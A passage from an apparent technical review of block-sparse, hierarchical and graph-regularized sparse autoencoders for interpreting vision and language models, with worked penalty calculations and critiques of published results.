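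| Constraint | Squared lengths of a block's atoms sum to at most 1 | Atoms in a block are orthonormal | Thresholds are positive |
| Trained parameters | Encoder, offsets, atoms | Atoms, one scale $\gamma$ | Encoder, offsets, atoms, thresholds |
| Loss | Squared error | Squared error | Squared error plus $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_{2,1}$ |

The Vanilla design is the closest to a TopK SAE. It limits the length of its atoms because longer atoms would need smaller coefficients, which would lower their block's rank.

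The Grassmannian design is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. It has no separate encoder, which roughly halves the number of parameters. With $\gamma = 1$, the coefficients are the coordinates of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. The atoms gradually drift from orthonormality during training, so a matrix factorisation restores it every 20 steps.

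The scale $\gamma$ corrects the size of the reconstruction. Suppose an activation is the sum of two unit vectors from different blocks, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Each vector adds 0.3 to the other block's coefficient, so both coefficients are 1.3 and the reconstruction is 30% too long. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.77 would fix this, but it would make the reconstruction too short for an activation that contains only one of the vectors.

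In the Group Lasso design, each block has its own learned threshold, so the number of active blocks varies between inputs. Fel and colleagues apply the L2,1 penalty only while the average number of active blocks exceeds a target. They compare this design with the others at equal average sparsity.

### Reading strength and position

For each image patch, a flat latent gives one number, while a block gives a strength and a position. The length $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and plotting it over the patches gives the same kind of heatmap as an SAE latent. The Grassmannian design is the only one in which this length always equals the length of the block's contribution to the reconstruction.

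The position comes from the principal component analysis mentioned earlier, which Fel and colleagues apply to the contributions from all the patches where the block is active. If the columns of $V_g$ are the principal directions, the coordinates of a patch within the concept are

$$u_g = V_g^\top D_g z_g$$

They display the first three coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar colours occupy similar positions in the block.

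*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) shows a DINOv3 block that responds to arches. The colours change from red at the bottom of an arch to green at the top, both in viaducts and in church arcades. This is a selected example, and the bottom of an arch is usually lower in the picture, so the colours may partly reflect the patch's position. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) reduce such effects by subtracting the average activation at each patch position before training.

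A smooth range of colours is not enough to show that a block holds one concept, because principal component analysis finds ordered directions in any set of points, including a set that combines several concepts.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested the designs on synthetic activations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of points from four of 128 known factors. Half the factors were line segments, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. The team rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that none dominated the loss.

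They matched each factor to the block whose firing best predicted its presence. Then, on test inputs that contained factor $i$, they compared the block's contribution $\hat{m}_i$ with the factor's true contribution $m_i$:

$$R^2(i) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_i^{(j)} - \hat{m}_i^{(j)} \rVert_2^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_i^{(j)} - \bar{m}_i \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $j$ runs over the inputs and $\bar{m}_i$ is the average true contribution. For the TopK SAE, they used as many of its best-fitting atoms as the factor had dimensions.

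| Method | Average $R^2$ | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 | |
| The three block designs | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE scores low because it spreads each factor over many atoms, and the score does not measure how well it reconstructs whole activations. The score also covers only inputs that contain the factor, so a block isn't directly penalized for firing when the factor is absent. The conditions also suited block methods well. For example, the best Vanilla setting had four active blocks, which was the true number of active factors.

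Francel proposed SMixAE for language models in 2026. It divides its hidden units into groups called experts, compresses each expert's output to a few numbers and keeps the experts with the largest outputs. It ranks experts across a whole batch of inputs. Before the compression, it applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values. Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each input. Together, these changes raised $R^2$ from 0.71 to 0.85.

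### Why MFA cannot represent a sum

MFA, short for mixture of factor analyzers, is an older statistical model that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models. It divides activation space into regions. Region $c$ has a centre $\mu_c$ and a low-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of a matrix $W_c$. The model assumes that each activation comes from just one region:

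$$x = \mu_c + W_c z_c + \varepsilon$$

Given an activation, Bayes' rule provides the probability $R_c(x)$ that region $c$ produced it. The reconstruction is an average over regions, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_c R_c(x)\,(\mu_c + W_c \hat{z}_c), \qquad \sum_c R_c(x) = 1$$

where $\hat{z}_c$ is the estimated position on the assumption that region $c$ was responsible.

Suppose that one factor varies along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical axis, and an activation contains one unit of each, which makes it (1, 1). Ignoring the centres and the noise, the horizontal region's best estimate is (1, 0) and the vertical region's is (0, 1). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the reconstruction is $(w, 1-w)$, which can never equal (1, 1). At equal weights it is (0.5, 0.5), half the correct size. The weights represent uncertainty about which region produced the activation,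 whereas a sum needs both contributions at full strength. (The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) would average to (1, 1), but MFA does not choose them, because it estimates each position as if the other factor were absent.)

A region with a larger subspace could represent several factors together. But there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four factors out of 128, far too many to give each combination its own region.

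Fel and colleagues repaired MFA by keeping its learned subspaces, selecting several that fit the activation well, and solving for all their coefficients together by least squares. In the two-factor example, this gives (1, 1). The average $R^2$ rose from 0.38 to 0.88, so MFA had learned useful subspaces but combined them badly. They consider the repair a heuristic because it abandons the assumption under which MFA learned those subspaces. The test data were sums by construction, so MFA's low score does not show that it describes real activations badly.

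### One factor split between two blocks

An independent test of the Grassmannian design gave weaker results. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* used a similar synthetic dataset and 256 blocks of three atoms, with four active at a time. The block design's average $R^2$ was 0.77. An SAE with the same number of parameters reached 0.36, and two methods for grouping its atoms after training raised this to 0.60 and 0.65. When some factors tended to occur together, the block design stayed at 0.77, while the grouping methods fell to 0.41 and 0.59.

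The reason for the lower score is unclear. The training settings differed, and Fel and colleagues chose the best result from a sweep. But in many of the errors, two blocks split one curved factor between them. Each block reconstructed different dimensions of the curve, and the two subspaces were nearly perpendicular. SAE atoms instead cover different parts of the curve.

Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent the splitting, and allowing eight active blocks made every factor split. The researchers followed 83 pairs of blocks that shared a factor during training. Both blocks began to respond to the same factor at around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces became more similar for a while, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. By then each block explained something that the other did not, so nothing in training favored removing either one. The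 researchers say they do not fully understand why this happens, since using two blocks for one factor takes up a slot that another factor could use.

Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, selects blocks in order of length and skips any block that overlaps noticeably with one already selected. Two blocks that share a factor can then no longer each represent part of it on the same input, so each has to learn the whole factor. This increases their overlap, and once it passes a second threshold, the method permanently excludes the block that has won less often. On the dataset with correlated factors, the proportion of well-recovered shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

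The opposite error also occurred, and up to three line-segment factors shared one three-dimensional block. Providing blocks of one, two and three dimensions did not help. Larger blocks tended to have longer coefficient vectors, so they were selected too often. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's dimension favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead, and two other selection rules also failed. A better assignment of factors to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training did not find it.

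### A single block for curves

InceptionV1 offers a partial check on real activations because researchers had already studied how it detects curves. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Gorton later found SAE latents that respond to curves at some of the orientations the neurons miss.

Fel and colleagues found one Grassmannian block, with 16 dimensions, that is active at every orientation. They generated images of curves at 1,800 angles and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ at each angle $\theta$. They then decomposed it into Fourier modes:

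$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \geq 1} \big(p_\omega \cos\omega\theta + q_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The vectors $p_\omega$ and $q_\omega$ span a plane in which the contribution goes around $\omega$ times as the curve makes one full turn. The first mode distinguishes all 360 degrees, the second repeats every 180 degrees, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. These three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

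A Fourier decomposition can describe any response, including noise, so higher modes alone are not evidence of structure. As a baseline, Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block.

| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
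| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode only, through the block | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First mode plus noise, through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second and third modes are hundreds of times stronger than in the noise baseline. They also make up a larger share of the network's own response than of the block's contribution, so the block did not create them.

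Fel and colleagues suggest that the second mode explains why some curve neurons respond equally to curves 180 degrees apart. However, narrow tuning also produces higher modes, because a single sine wave cannot form a narrow peak. If many evenly spaced detectors each switched on for a quarter of the circle, the first three modes would hold 54%, 27% and 6% of their variance. The noise baseline does not distinguish narrow tuning from separate representations of each symmetry.

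The result shows that a block can hold a curved feature that neurons and SAE latents split into many pieces. It covers only one block, chosen because it responds to curves, so it does not show how many other features in InceptionV1 are each held in a single block.

### Comparisons across DINOv3

Fel and colleagues compared entire dictionaries on DINOv3 with an SAE, which was the Vanilla design with a block size of 1. One test measured how well a single block detects each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class and block, they fitted a direction inside the block, scored each image by its highest value along that direction over 196 patches, and set a threshold. For each class, they kept the block with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the class detected.

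Blocks had higher F1 scores than the SAE at every sparsity level, and the gap widened with block size. Part of the gap arises because a larger block gives the classifier more directions to choose from, while an SAE latent has only one.

Fel and colleagues also measured how smoothly a concept's strength varies across an image. For the eight strongest concepts in each image, they summed the absolute differences between neighbouring patches (total variation) and, separately, the squared differences. With 64 active units, maps from blocks of four were about five times smoother than those from the SAE.

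We would expect this if a block keeps a continuous feature together. As a feature moves around a circle, each of its two coordinates repeatedly passes through zero, but the length of the pair stays constant. However, combining unrelated latents into one length could also smooth the map, so grouping SAE atoms at random would be a useful control. A smooth map also isn't necessarily accurate, since a map with the same value everywhere would be perfectly smooth.

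Linear classifiers trained on the full codes were better than classifiers trained on the raw activations at recognising object classes, but slightly worse at labelling image regions and estimating depth.

Grouping atoms also does not guarantee that each block has a clear meaning. Chang and Krutsylo used object outlines to guide the training of a Vanilla dictionary on DINOv3. They initialized each guided block with the main directions in patches of one object category, then trained it to respond to the object and to reconstruct the difference between the object and its surroundings. A language model, which was not told which method had produced each block, judged whether each of three pairs of the block's strongest patches shared a specific meaning, such as an object part or material.

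Guided blocks passed on 93.4% of pairs. A Vanilla dictionary trained with the same object losses, but without the special starting point or the automatic adjustment of the loss weights, passed on 67.9%. These dictionaries had only 75 blocks, far fewer than most dictionaries in Fel and colleagues' experiments, so some mixing was likely. Still, the comparison suggests that blocks with the same architecture can differ greatly in clarity depending on how they were trained.

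Guidance also somewhat improved detection of categories that Chang and Krutsylo had excluded from the guidance. They picked one block for each of these categories after training. The guided dictionary detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the category, compared with 59.2% for the Vanilla dictionary with object losses, at a false-positive rate of about 5% for both.

### How many dimensions a block uses

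A block may not use all the dimensions it has. Fel and colleagues estimate how many it uses by the *stable rank*. If $C_g$ is the covariance matrix of a block's code while the block is active, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\lVert C_g \rVert_F^2}{\lVert C_g \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\lambda_1^2}$$

The measure is 1 if the code varies in a single direction and $b$ if it varies equally in all $b$ dimensions. On DINOv3, its average settled between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues conclude that the model's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

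The stable rank gives little weight to smaller directions of variation. If each Fourier mode of the InceptionV1 curve block splits its variance equally between two directions, the block's stable rank is only about 2.3, even though the first four modes span eight dimensions and contain 96% of the variance. A three-dimensional block therefore could not fully represent this feature.

Another measure, the *effective rank*, gives more weight to smaller directions. For 16-dimensional blocks, it was about 10 in the Vanilla and Grassmannian designs and about 3 in the Group Lasso design. The estimate of two to four dimensions therefore depends on which measure is used. A high rank also does not prove that a single concept is multi-dimensional, because several one-dimensional concepts can share a block, as some did in the synthetic test.

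Block size also affects the number of bits needed to describe the activations, which Fel and colleagues use as a separate argument for small blocks.

### Lighting and shadow

To look for concepts not tied to particular objects, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They ranked the DINOv3 blocks by how closely their contributions varied with the lighting across all twelve objects. Of the two blocks that stood out, one followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object and the other followed the volume of the cast shadow.

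Both blocks were active for every model. The first block's length followed the true brightness as the sun circled the object, at every elevation from 15 to 90 degrees. Because the rendering software sets the lighting exactly, this is a stronger check than looking at the photographs that activate a block most.

But the researchers found these blocks by searching the dictionary for the best matches to the lighting, and the scenes were artificial. The result also does not show an advantage over an SAE. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to divide lighting among many latents, but the block's length followed brightness, and length is a single number that one SAE latent could in principle reproduce.

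### Steering image generation

In the SDXL experiments, Fel and colleagues changed the model's activations to see how its images changed. They prompted the model for a pretzel and held a 16-dimensional pretzel block at a chosen value during four steps of image generation. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

They also fitted the activations in a block with a Kohonen map, a flexible grid whose neighbouring points settle near each other in the data. Setting the block to each grid point in turn changed the brim, crown and orientation of a hat, or the milk pattern, spoon and cup of a coffee. Nearby grid points usually gave similar images, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

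These are selected examples without numerical scores. Fel and colleagues argue that moving within the dense parts of a block keeps the images realistic, unlike moving in an arbitrary direction, but the examples do not measure this. Comparing them with changes of the same size in a random subspace, or along several SAE atoms, would show how much of the control over the images comes from the block.

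*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* briefly reports that in DINOv3 and CLIP (a model trained on images and their captions), removing or adding blocks affected the features they represented. But most features were split across several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect.

### Beyond still images

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies block featurizers to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It reports blocks for perception, language, the robot's position, and task progress. It also finds that blocks capture the geometry of the activations better than SAEs do.

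Fel and colleagues doubt that block sparsity suits language or video directly, and they expect hierarchical or temporal structure to require a different rule. The evidence from language models is mixed. SASA kept related words in fewer units than flat SAEs did, but it reconstructed activations less accurately. In most settings, Shafran and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B more effectively with MFA's region centres than with SAE latents, even though MFA does not represent sums.

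## Sharing between neighbouring atoms, and the blur it can add

In a block dictionary, each atom belongs to one block and has no relation to atoms outside it. On a grid or a tree, an atom can belong to several groups, so it has close and distant neighbours. Neighbouring atoms can then be coupled in two ways. A penalty on overlapping groups acts on the codes, penalizing neighbours less than distant atoms for being active together. A smoothness penalty acts on the atoms themselves, pulling neighbours' directions toward each other. Smoothing can reduce noise, but it can also erase a rare feature.

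### Overlapping groups on a grid

Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, trained a dictionary on small pieces of photographs. They arranged 400 atoms on a 20 × 20 grid and joined its opposite edges, so that no atom lies at a border. Every 3 × 3 neighbourhood is a group, and the penalty is the sum of the groups' lengths:

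$$\psi(z) = \sum_{g} \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

This has the same form as the L2,1 norm, except that each atom now belongs to nine groups. Suppose two atoms are active with coefficients of 1. The penalty depends on how far apart they are:

| Position of the second atom | Groups containing both | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the first | 6 | 14.5 |
| Diagonally next to it | 4 | 15.7 |
| Two steps along the row | 3 | 16.2 |
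| Three or more steps along the row | 0 | 18 |

Training therefore tends to place atoms that fire together near each other. Mairal and colleagues trained on 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, after removing the average brightness and the correlations between pixels. With groups of 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 atoms, the atoms formed smooth maps of small oriented edge detectors. The maps resemble those Hyvärinen and colleagues obtained in 2001 with a related method, topographic independent component analysis.

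Nothing in the penalty compares the directions of two atoms, so the similarity of neighbours arises indirectly. At each training step, atom $d_j$ moves by an amount proportional to

$$z_j\,(x - Dz)$$

where $D$ is the matrix of atoms and $x - Dz$ is the leftover error. All the atoms active on a patch therefore move along the same line.

The penalty also favours near-copies. One atom with a coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 9. If two identical neighbours share that coefficient equally, the penalty falls to 7.2, and with nine copies filling a 3 × 3 square it falls to 4.8. Copied atoms lowered the penalty of the Group SAEs in the same way. A smooth map may be a form of feature splitting in which the pieces lie side by side, which would make them easier to find without reducing their number.

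An atom can still be active alone. But if two active atoms have one inactive atom between them, every group that contains the middle atom also contains an active one. Giving the middle atom a small coefficient then adds almost nothing to the penalty, so atoms can become active even when their pattern is barely present. Mairal and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure how often this happened.

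### Parents and children

For a tree, each group consists of an atom and all its descendants. When the penalty sets a group to zero, it switches off the whole subtree, so a child can normally fire only if its parent does. In their tree experiments, Mairal and colleagues used the largest coefficient in each group instead of the group's length. For a parent with coefficient $p$ and one child with coefficient $c$, the penalty is

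$$\max(|p|, |c|) + |c|$$

A parent active alone with a coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 1, and a child active alone with the same coefficient has a penalty of 2. When both are active with coefficients of 1, the penalty is still 2, because the parent adds to it only when its coefficient exceeds the child's.

This changes the incentive for feature absorption. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S", let $v$ be a perpendicular direction for whatever else distinguishes the word "short", and let the activation for "short" be $u + v$. The dictionary needs an atom for $u$ because of other words. It can represent "short" with separate atoms for $u$ and $v$, each with a coefficient of 1, or with a single atom along $u + v$ and a coefficient of 1.41. The L1 penalty is 2 for the separate atoms and 1.41 for the single atom, which favors absorption. If the atom for "short" is a child of the atom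 for $u$, the tree penalty is 2 for the separate atoms and 2.83 for the single atom, which favors keeping both atoms active.

The result depends on the norm. With group lengths instead of largest coefficients, the totals are 2.41 and 2.83, but an intermediate solution in which the child atom carries about a third of $u$ has a lower penalty than either.

Mairal and colleagues trained trees of 71 and 151 atoms on 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Atoms near the root held coarse patterns, and children often looked like sharper versions of their parents. The researchers caution that these pictures do not show the tree is useful. The only measured benefit they cite is in filling in missing pixels, where trees helped when there was a lot of noise.

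Trees are also easier to compute with than grids. A single pass of block soft-thresholds, from the leaves to the root, applies the tree penalty to a set of coefficients exactly. For example, suppose the penalty uses group lengths, the threshold is 1, and the coefficients start at 3 for the parent and 2 for the child. The pass first reduces the child to 1, then shrinks the pair from (3, 1) to about (2.05, 0.68). For overlapping groups on a grid, Mairal and colleagues had to use an iterative method that gives each group its own copy of the coefficients and gradually makes the copies agree. An SAE computes its code in one pass, so it could imitate the tree rule more easily than the grid rule.

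Even if a parent atom is active whenever any of its children is, the tree may not reflect a semantic hierarchy. A very common atom will be active whenever many unrelated rare ones are, so it could be mistaken for their parent. Plascencia cites an argument by Cao and colleagues that a semantic hierarchy requires both the parent-child activation pattern and a condition on reconstruction.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* defines its hierarchy geometrically. Each top-level latent detects a general concept, such as "dog", and has a small subspace for more specific ones. The activation for "corgi" is then the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector in that latent's subspace.

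### Pulling the atoms together

Now suppose that the penalty compares the atoms themselves. The following calculation is an illustration, not a description of any published dictionary. Let each example belong to one atom, with a coefficient of 1, and let atom $w_i$ have $n_i$ examples with mean $m_i$. Add a penalty of strength $\mu$ on the squared distance between neighbouring atoms:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_{x \in X_i} \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i \sim j} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_2^2$$

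Here $X_i$ is the set of examples for atom $i$, and the last sum counts each pair of neighbours once. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is zero:

$$n_i(w_i - m_i) + \mu\sum_{j \in N(i)}(w_i - w_j) = 0$$

If atom $i$ has $q_i$ neighbours, forming the set $N(i)$, solving for $w_i$ gives

$$w_i = \frac{n_i m_i + \mu\sum_{j \in N(i)} w_j}{n_i + \mu q_i}$$

The neighbours' average therefore has a weight of $s_i = \mu q_i/(n_i + \mu q_i)$. With $\mu = 5$ and four neighbours, an atom with 20 examples takes half its value from its neighbours, while an atom with 1,980 examples takes 1%.

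Whether this helps depends on how similar the neighbours are. Let $V$ be the average squared length of the noise in one example, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the atom's true pattern and its neighbours' average, which we hold fixed. Without pooling, the expected squared error is $V/n$. With pooling it is

$$(1-s)^2\,\frac{V}{n} + s^2\Delta^2$$

The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the error that the neighbours add. For $V = 1$, the results are:

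| Examples | Weight on neighbours | No pooling | Pooling, $\Delta^2 = 0.05$ | Pooling, $\Delta^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.513 |
| 1,980 | 1% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

For unit vectors, $\Delta^2 = 0.05$ means a cosine similarity of 0.975 between the rare atom's pattern and its neighbours' average. In that case, pooling halves the atom's error. But if the two are perpendicular ($\Delta^2 = 2$), pooling makes the error ten times as large, and the atom ends up midway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each.

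The error is smallest when $\mu q = V/\Delta^2$, regardless of the number of examples. A single $\mu$ is therefore ideal for every atom only if all atoms have the same noise and the same distance from their neighbours. A rare feature that is unlike its neighbours needs a weaker penalty than the rest, but the objective does not provide one.

The blur can also reinforce itself. As a rare atom tilts toward its neighbours, it may lose some of its examples to a neighbour that now fits them better. With 10 examples left, the neighbours' weight rises to two thirds, and with none left, the atom is the average of its neighbours. Sharing can therefore blur an atom that represents only one pattern, whereas an atom in a flat dictionary blurs because it represents several.

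More data would not necessarily solve the problem. SAE losses are usually averages over tokens, so the share of tokens that contain the feature matters, not their number. Doubling the data would halve the variance of each atom's mean but leave the neighbours' weight unchanged.

In an actual dictionary, the coefficients vary and several atoms are active at once. The sum of squared coefficients replaces $n_i$, and each atom fits what the other active atoms leave unexplained. Atoms for frequent, strong features still move less toward their neighbours than atoms for rare, weak ones.

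Researchers have coupled weights like this in vision networks themselves. *Beyond topography* (2025) describes one network trained to make the weights of neighbouring units as similar as possible. It contrasts such methods with self-organising maps, which arrange the features of a finished network on a surface. Arranging a finished dictionary this way would not blur it, because the atoms would stay the same.

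### Graph penalties on neural activations

A brief search found no published test of a topographic SAE on a network's activations, though it could have missed one. *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules* (2021) comes close, but its inputs were images rather than another network's activations. It arranged the latents of a variational autoencoder, which samples its code from a probability distribution, on a wrapped grid with 5 × 5 groups. Training on images of handwritten digits organised the latents by digit, slant and width.

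Some evidence supports trying a grid on language models. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that SAE features that fire in the same documents tend to lie near each other in activation space, with one region for code and mathematics and another for English text. The pattern is coarse, though, and it appeared in ordinary SAEs without any topographic rule.

Work on activations has used graphs more often than grids. A graph gives each pair of latents a weight $W_{ij}$, and its *Laplacian* $L$ is a matrix for which

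$$z^\top L z = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

*Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization* (2018) added this penalty to autoencoders and classifiers, using grids and hierarchies as graphs. It couples codes, as overlapping groups do, but has a different effect. For two linked latents with a weight of 1, the code (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, while (1, 1) has none. The penalty therefore discourages a latent from firing without its neighbours and does not by itself favor sparse codes. (Applied to the atoms instead of the code, the same formula gives the smoothness penalty in the illustration.)

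Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025) tested a graph penalty on GPT-2 in *From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*. Their crosscoder, a dictionary that spans layers, encodes the activations of one layer and reconstructs those of the next. The graph links sentences with similar embeddings. They checked how many of the 64 nearest neighbours in the code were also neighbours in the graph.

| Penalty | Latents active on average | $R^2$ | Correct neighbours among 64 |
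|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7.2% | 0.940 | 1.29% |
| Graph | 15.3% | 0.935 | 1.34% |
| Each coefficient pulled toward zero | 86.8% | 0.687 | not reported |

Li, Panteleev and colleagues consider the graph version a success, but the evidence is thin. Its small lead in correct neighbours reverses when the search extends to 256, and a second measure, which accounts for the neighbours' ranking, slightly favours L1. The graph version also used about twice as many latents per input for slightly worse reconstruction. They report that 84.7% of its latents were "dead", meaning they never fired. That figure is exactly 100% minus the average firing rate, and the median latent did fire, so it seems to be the share of latents inactive on a typical input. It is also unclear what the penalty coupled, because their formula compares latents while their graph links sentences.

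Li, Panteleev and colleagues derive the graph penalty from a Gaussian prior on the code. The same framework allows a block-structured prior, in which latents of one category are correlated. If two latents have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the prior's penalty is 0.56 for the code (1, 1), 1.39 for (1, 0) and 5 for (1, −1). This prior therefore penalizes most of a ring of months, unlike a block-sparse rule. They report no results for block-structured priors on GPT-2.

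Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simpler variational SAE with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model. It added random noise to each coefficient, and its prior pulled each one toward zero separately. It reconstructed activations less accurately than an ordinary TopK SAE, had far more dead latents and was slightly harder to interpret. Because the prior treated all the latents alike, this result is not evidence against structured priors.

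The largest measured gain comes from a penalty that relates the entries within each atom rather than relating atoms to each other. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) link entries of the activation vector that rise and fall together across prompts. Their penalty grows when linked entries have different values in the same atom. They trained the SAE on one averaged activation per prompt, with an extra loss for predicting whether the prompt was harmful, and used the atoms to steer Llama-3-8B toward refusing harmful requests.

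Yeon and colleagues score the result as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. On the JailbreakBench prompts, adding the graph penalty raised the score from 58.8 to 78.9 points, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. In another comparison, three other ways of building the graph from the activations scored between 82.8 and 86.7, a random graph scored 60.1, and no graph scored 53.6. The real correlations between entries therefore matter. But these experiments measured steering, and an atom can steer well without having a clear meaning or reappearing in another training run.

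### Weighted groups and nested dictionaries

Another approach to hierarchy gives some latents a weaker sparsity penalty. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, propose the Exponentially-Weighted Group SAE (EWG-SAE), which divides its latents into five groups. The penalty halves from one group to the next:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\mathrm{base}} \times 0.5^k$$

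The "short" example suggests how this could reduce absorption. Suppose each group has an L1 penalty, and the penalty on the latent for "starts with S" is a fraction $r$ of the penalty on the latent for "short". If reconstruction is exact, minimizing the total penalty reduces the general latent's coefficient on the word "short" by a share $r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or to zero if this exceeds 1. The reduction is 58% for $r = 1/2$, 26% for $r = 1/4$ and 6% for $r = 1/16$, which is the largest difference in penalty among five groups. There would therefore still be a lot of absorption between neighbouring groups. Reducing absorption this way also requires general features to end up in the lightly penalized groups, which is plausible because placing frequent latents there lowers the total penalty most.

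Li and Ren claim lower absorption and state-of-the-art reconstruction, but their abstract gives no figures for either. They also say that negative correlations between groups confirm a hierarchy. But if a child fires only with its parent, the two should be positively correlated. A negative correlation could mean that latents in different groups replace one another, as they do in absorption.

The Matryoshka SAE instead changes the reconstruction loss, which adds up the errors from each nested prefix (the first $m$ atoms):

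$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i w_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the prefix sizes, and the largest prefix is the whole dictionary.

Suppose the atom for "starts with S" is in the inner prefix and the atom for "short" is outside it. On the word "short", the inner prefix has a squared error of 1 if the "starts with S" atom fires and 2 if it doesn't. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation exactly in both cases, so only the inner term penalizes absorption. This penalty disappears if every prefix contains both atoms or neither. The same term causes the hedging described earlier.

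Plascencia describes a synthetic test by Bussmann and colleagues in which each child feature occurred only with its parent. Standard SAEs absorbed the parent features, and Matryoshka SAEs absorbed them less. The language-model results described earlier are less consistent.

Flat SAEs also miss features for reasons other than hierarchy. In his synthetic experiments, Plascencia varied the share of features in parent-child pairs. At one penalty strength, the typical true feature's cosine similarity with its closest atom fell from 0.58 with no pairs to 0.47 when every feature was in a pair. Pairing also made the child features 32 times less frequent, which may explain some of the drop. Even without pairs, none of the 20 runs recovered a single feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so these SAEs had a problem that a rule for parents and children would not address.

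## Sharing across neighbouring patches, tokens, modalities and layers

A sparsity rule can link the codes of different inputs instead of linking atoms. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often show the same object, neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same topic, and a caption describes the same scene as its picture. A dictionary that treats every activation separately does not use these relationships.

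Training that links inputs by rewarding agreement between neighbours may also remove real differences between them, such as an object's edge or the start of a new topic. This risk is similar to the blur that coupled atoms can cause. In all the methods below, the trained encoder still processes one activation at a time, so it cannot copy a code from one patch or token to the next. Over-smoothing would instead lead the dictionary to learn latents that respond to what neighbours have in common and miss what separates them.

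### Image patches

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* presents S²AE, a method designed to make each latent fire on one coherent part of an image. The researchers trained it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text together. In an ordinary TopK SAE on this model, a latent for a park bench may also fire on the surrounding grass.

The researchers first divide each image into 20 regions. Two patches count as close if the attention between them is strong, meaning the model draws heavily on one when it processes the other. The researchers average the attention over all layers, turn it into a distance, and multiply this by the patches' distance on the image grid raised to the power 0.02. In a 24 × 24 grid, that factor is 0.93 for a corner patch and its neighbour, and 1 for opposite corners. Even this small difference can affect the regions,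 probably because the attention between most pairs of patches is weak, which leaves their attention-based distances nearly equal.

Training then adds two penalties to the TopK loss. Both depend on where a latent fires and ignore how strongly. If latent $j$ fires on $m_{jg}$ patches of region $g$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j}\sqrt{m_{jg}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{g}\sqrt{m_{jg}}\Big)^2$$

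where $G$ is the number of regions and $N$ the number of latents. The group penalty is the L2,1 norm with the patches of one region as the group. The exclusive penalty makes regions compete for each latent. Here are the two sums, without the factors in front, for several ways to cover 16 patches:

| Firing pattern | Group | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| One latent on 16 patches of one region | 4 | 16 |
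| 16 latents, each on one patch of that region | 16 | 16 |
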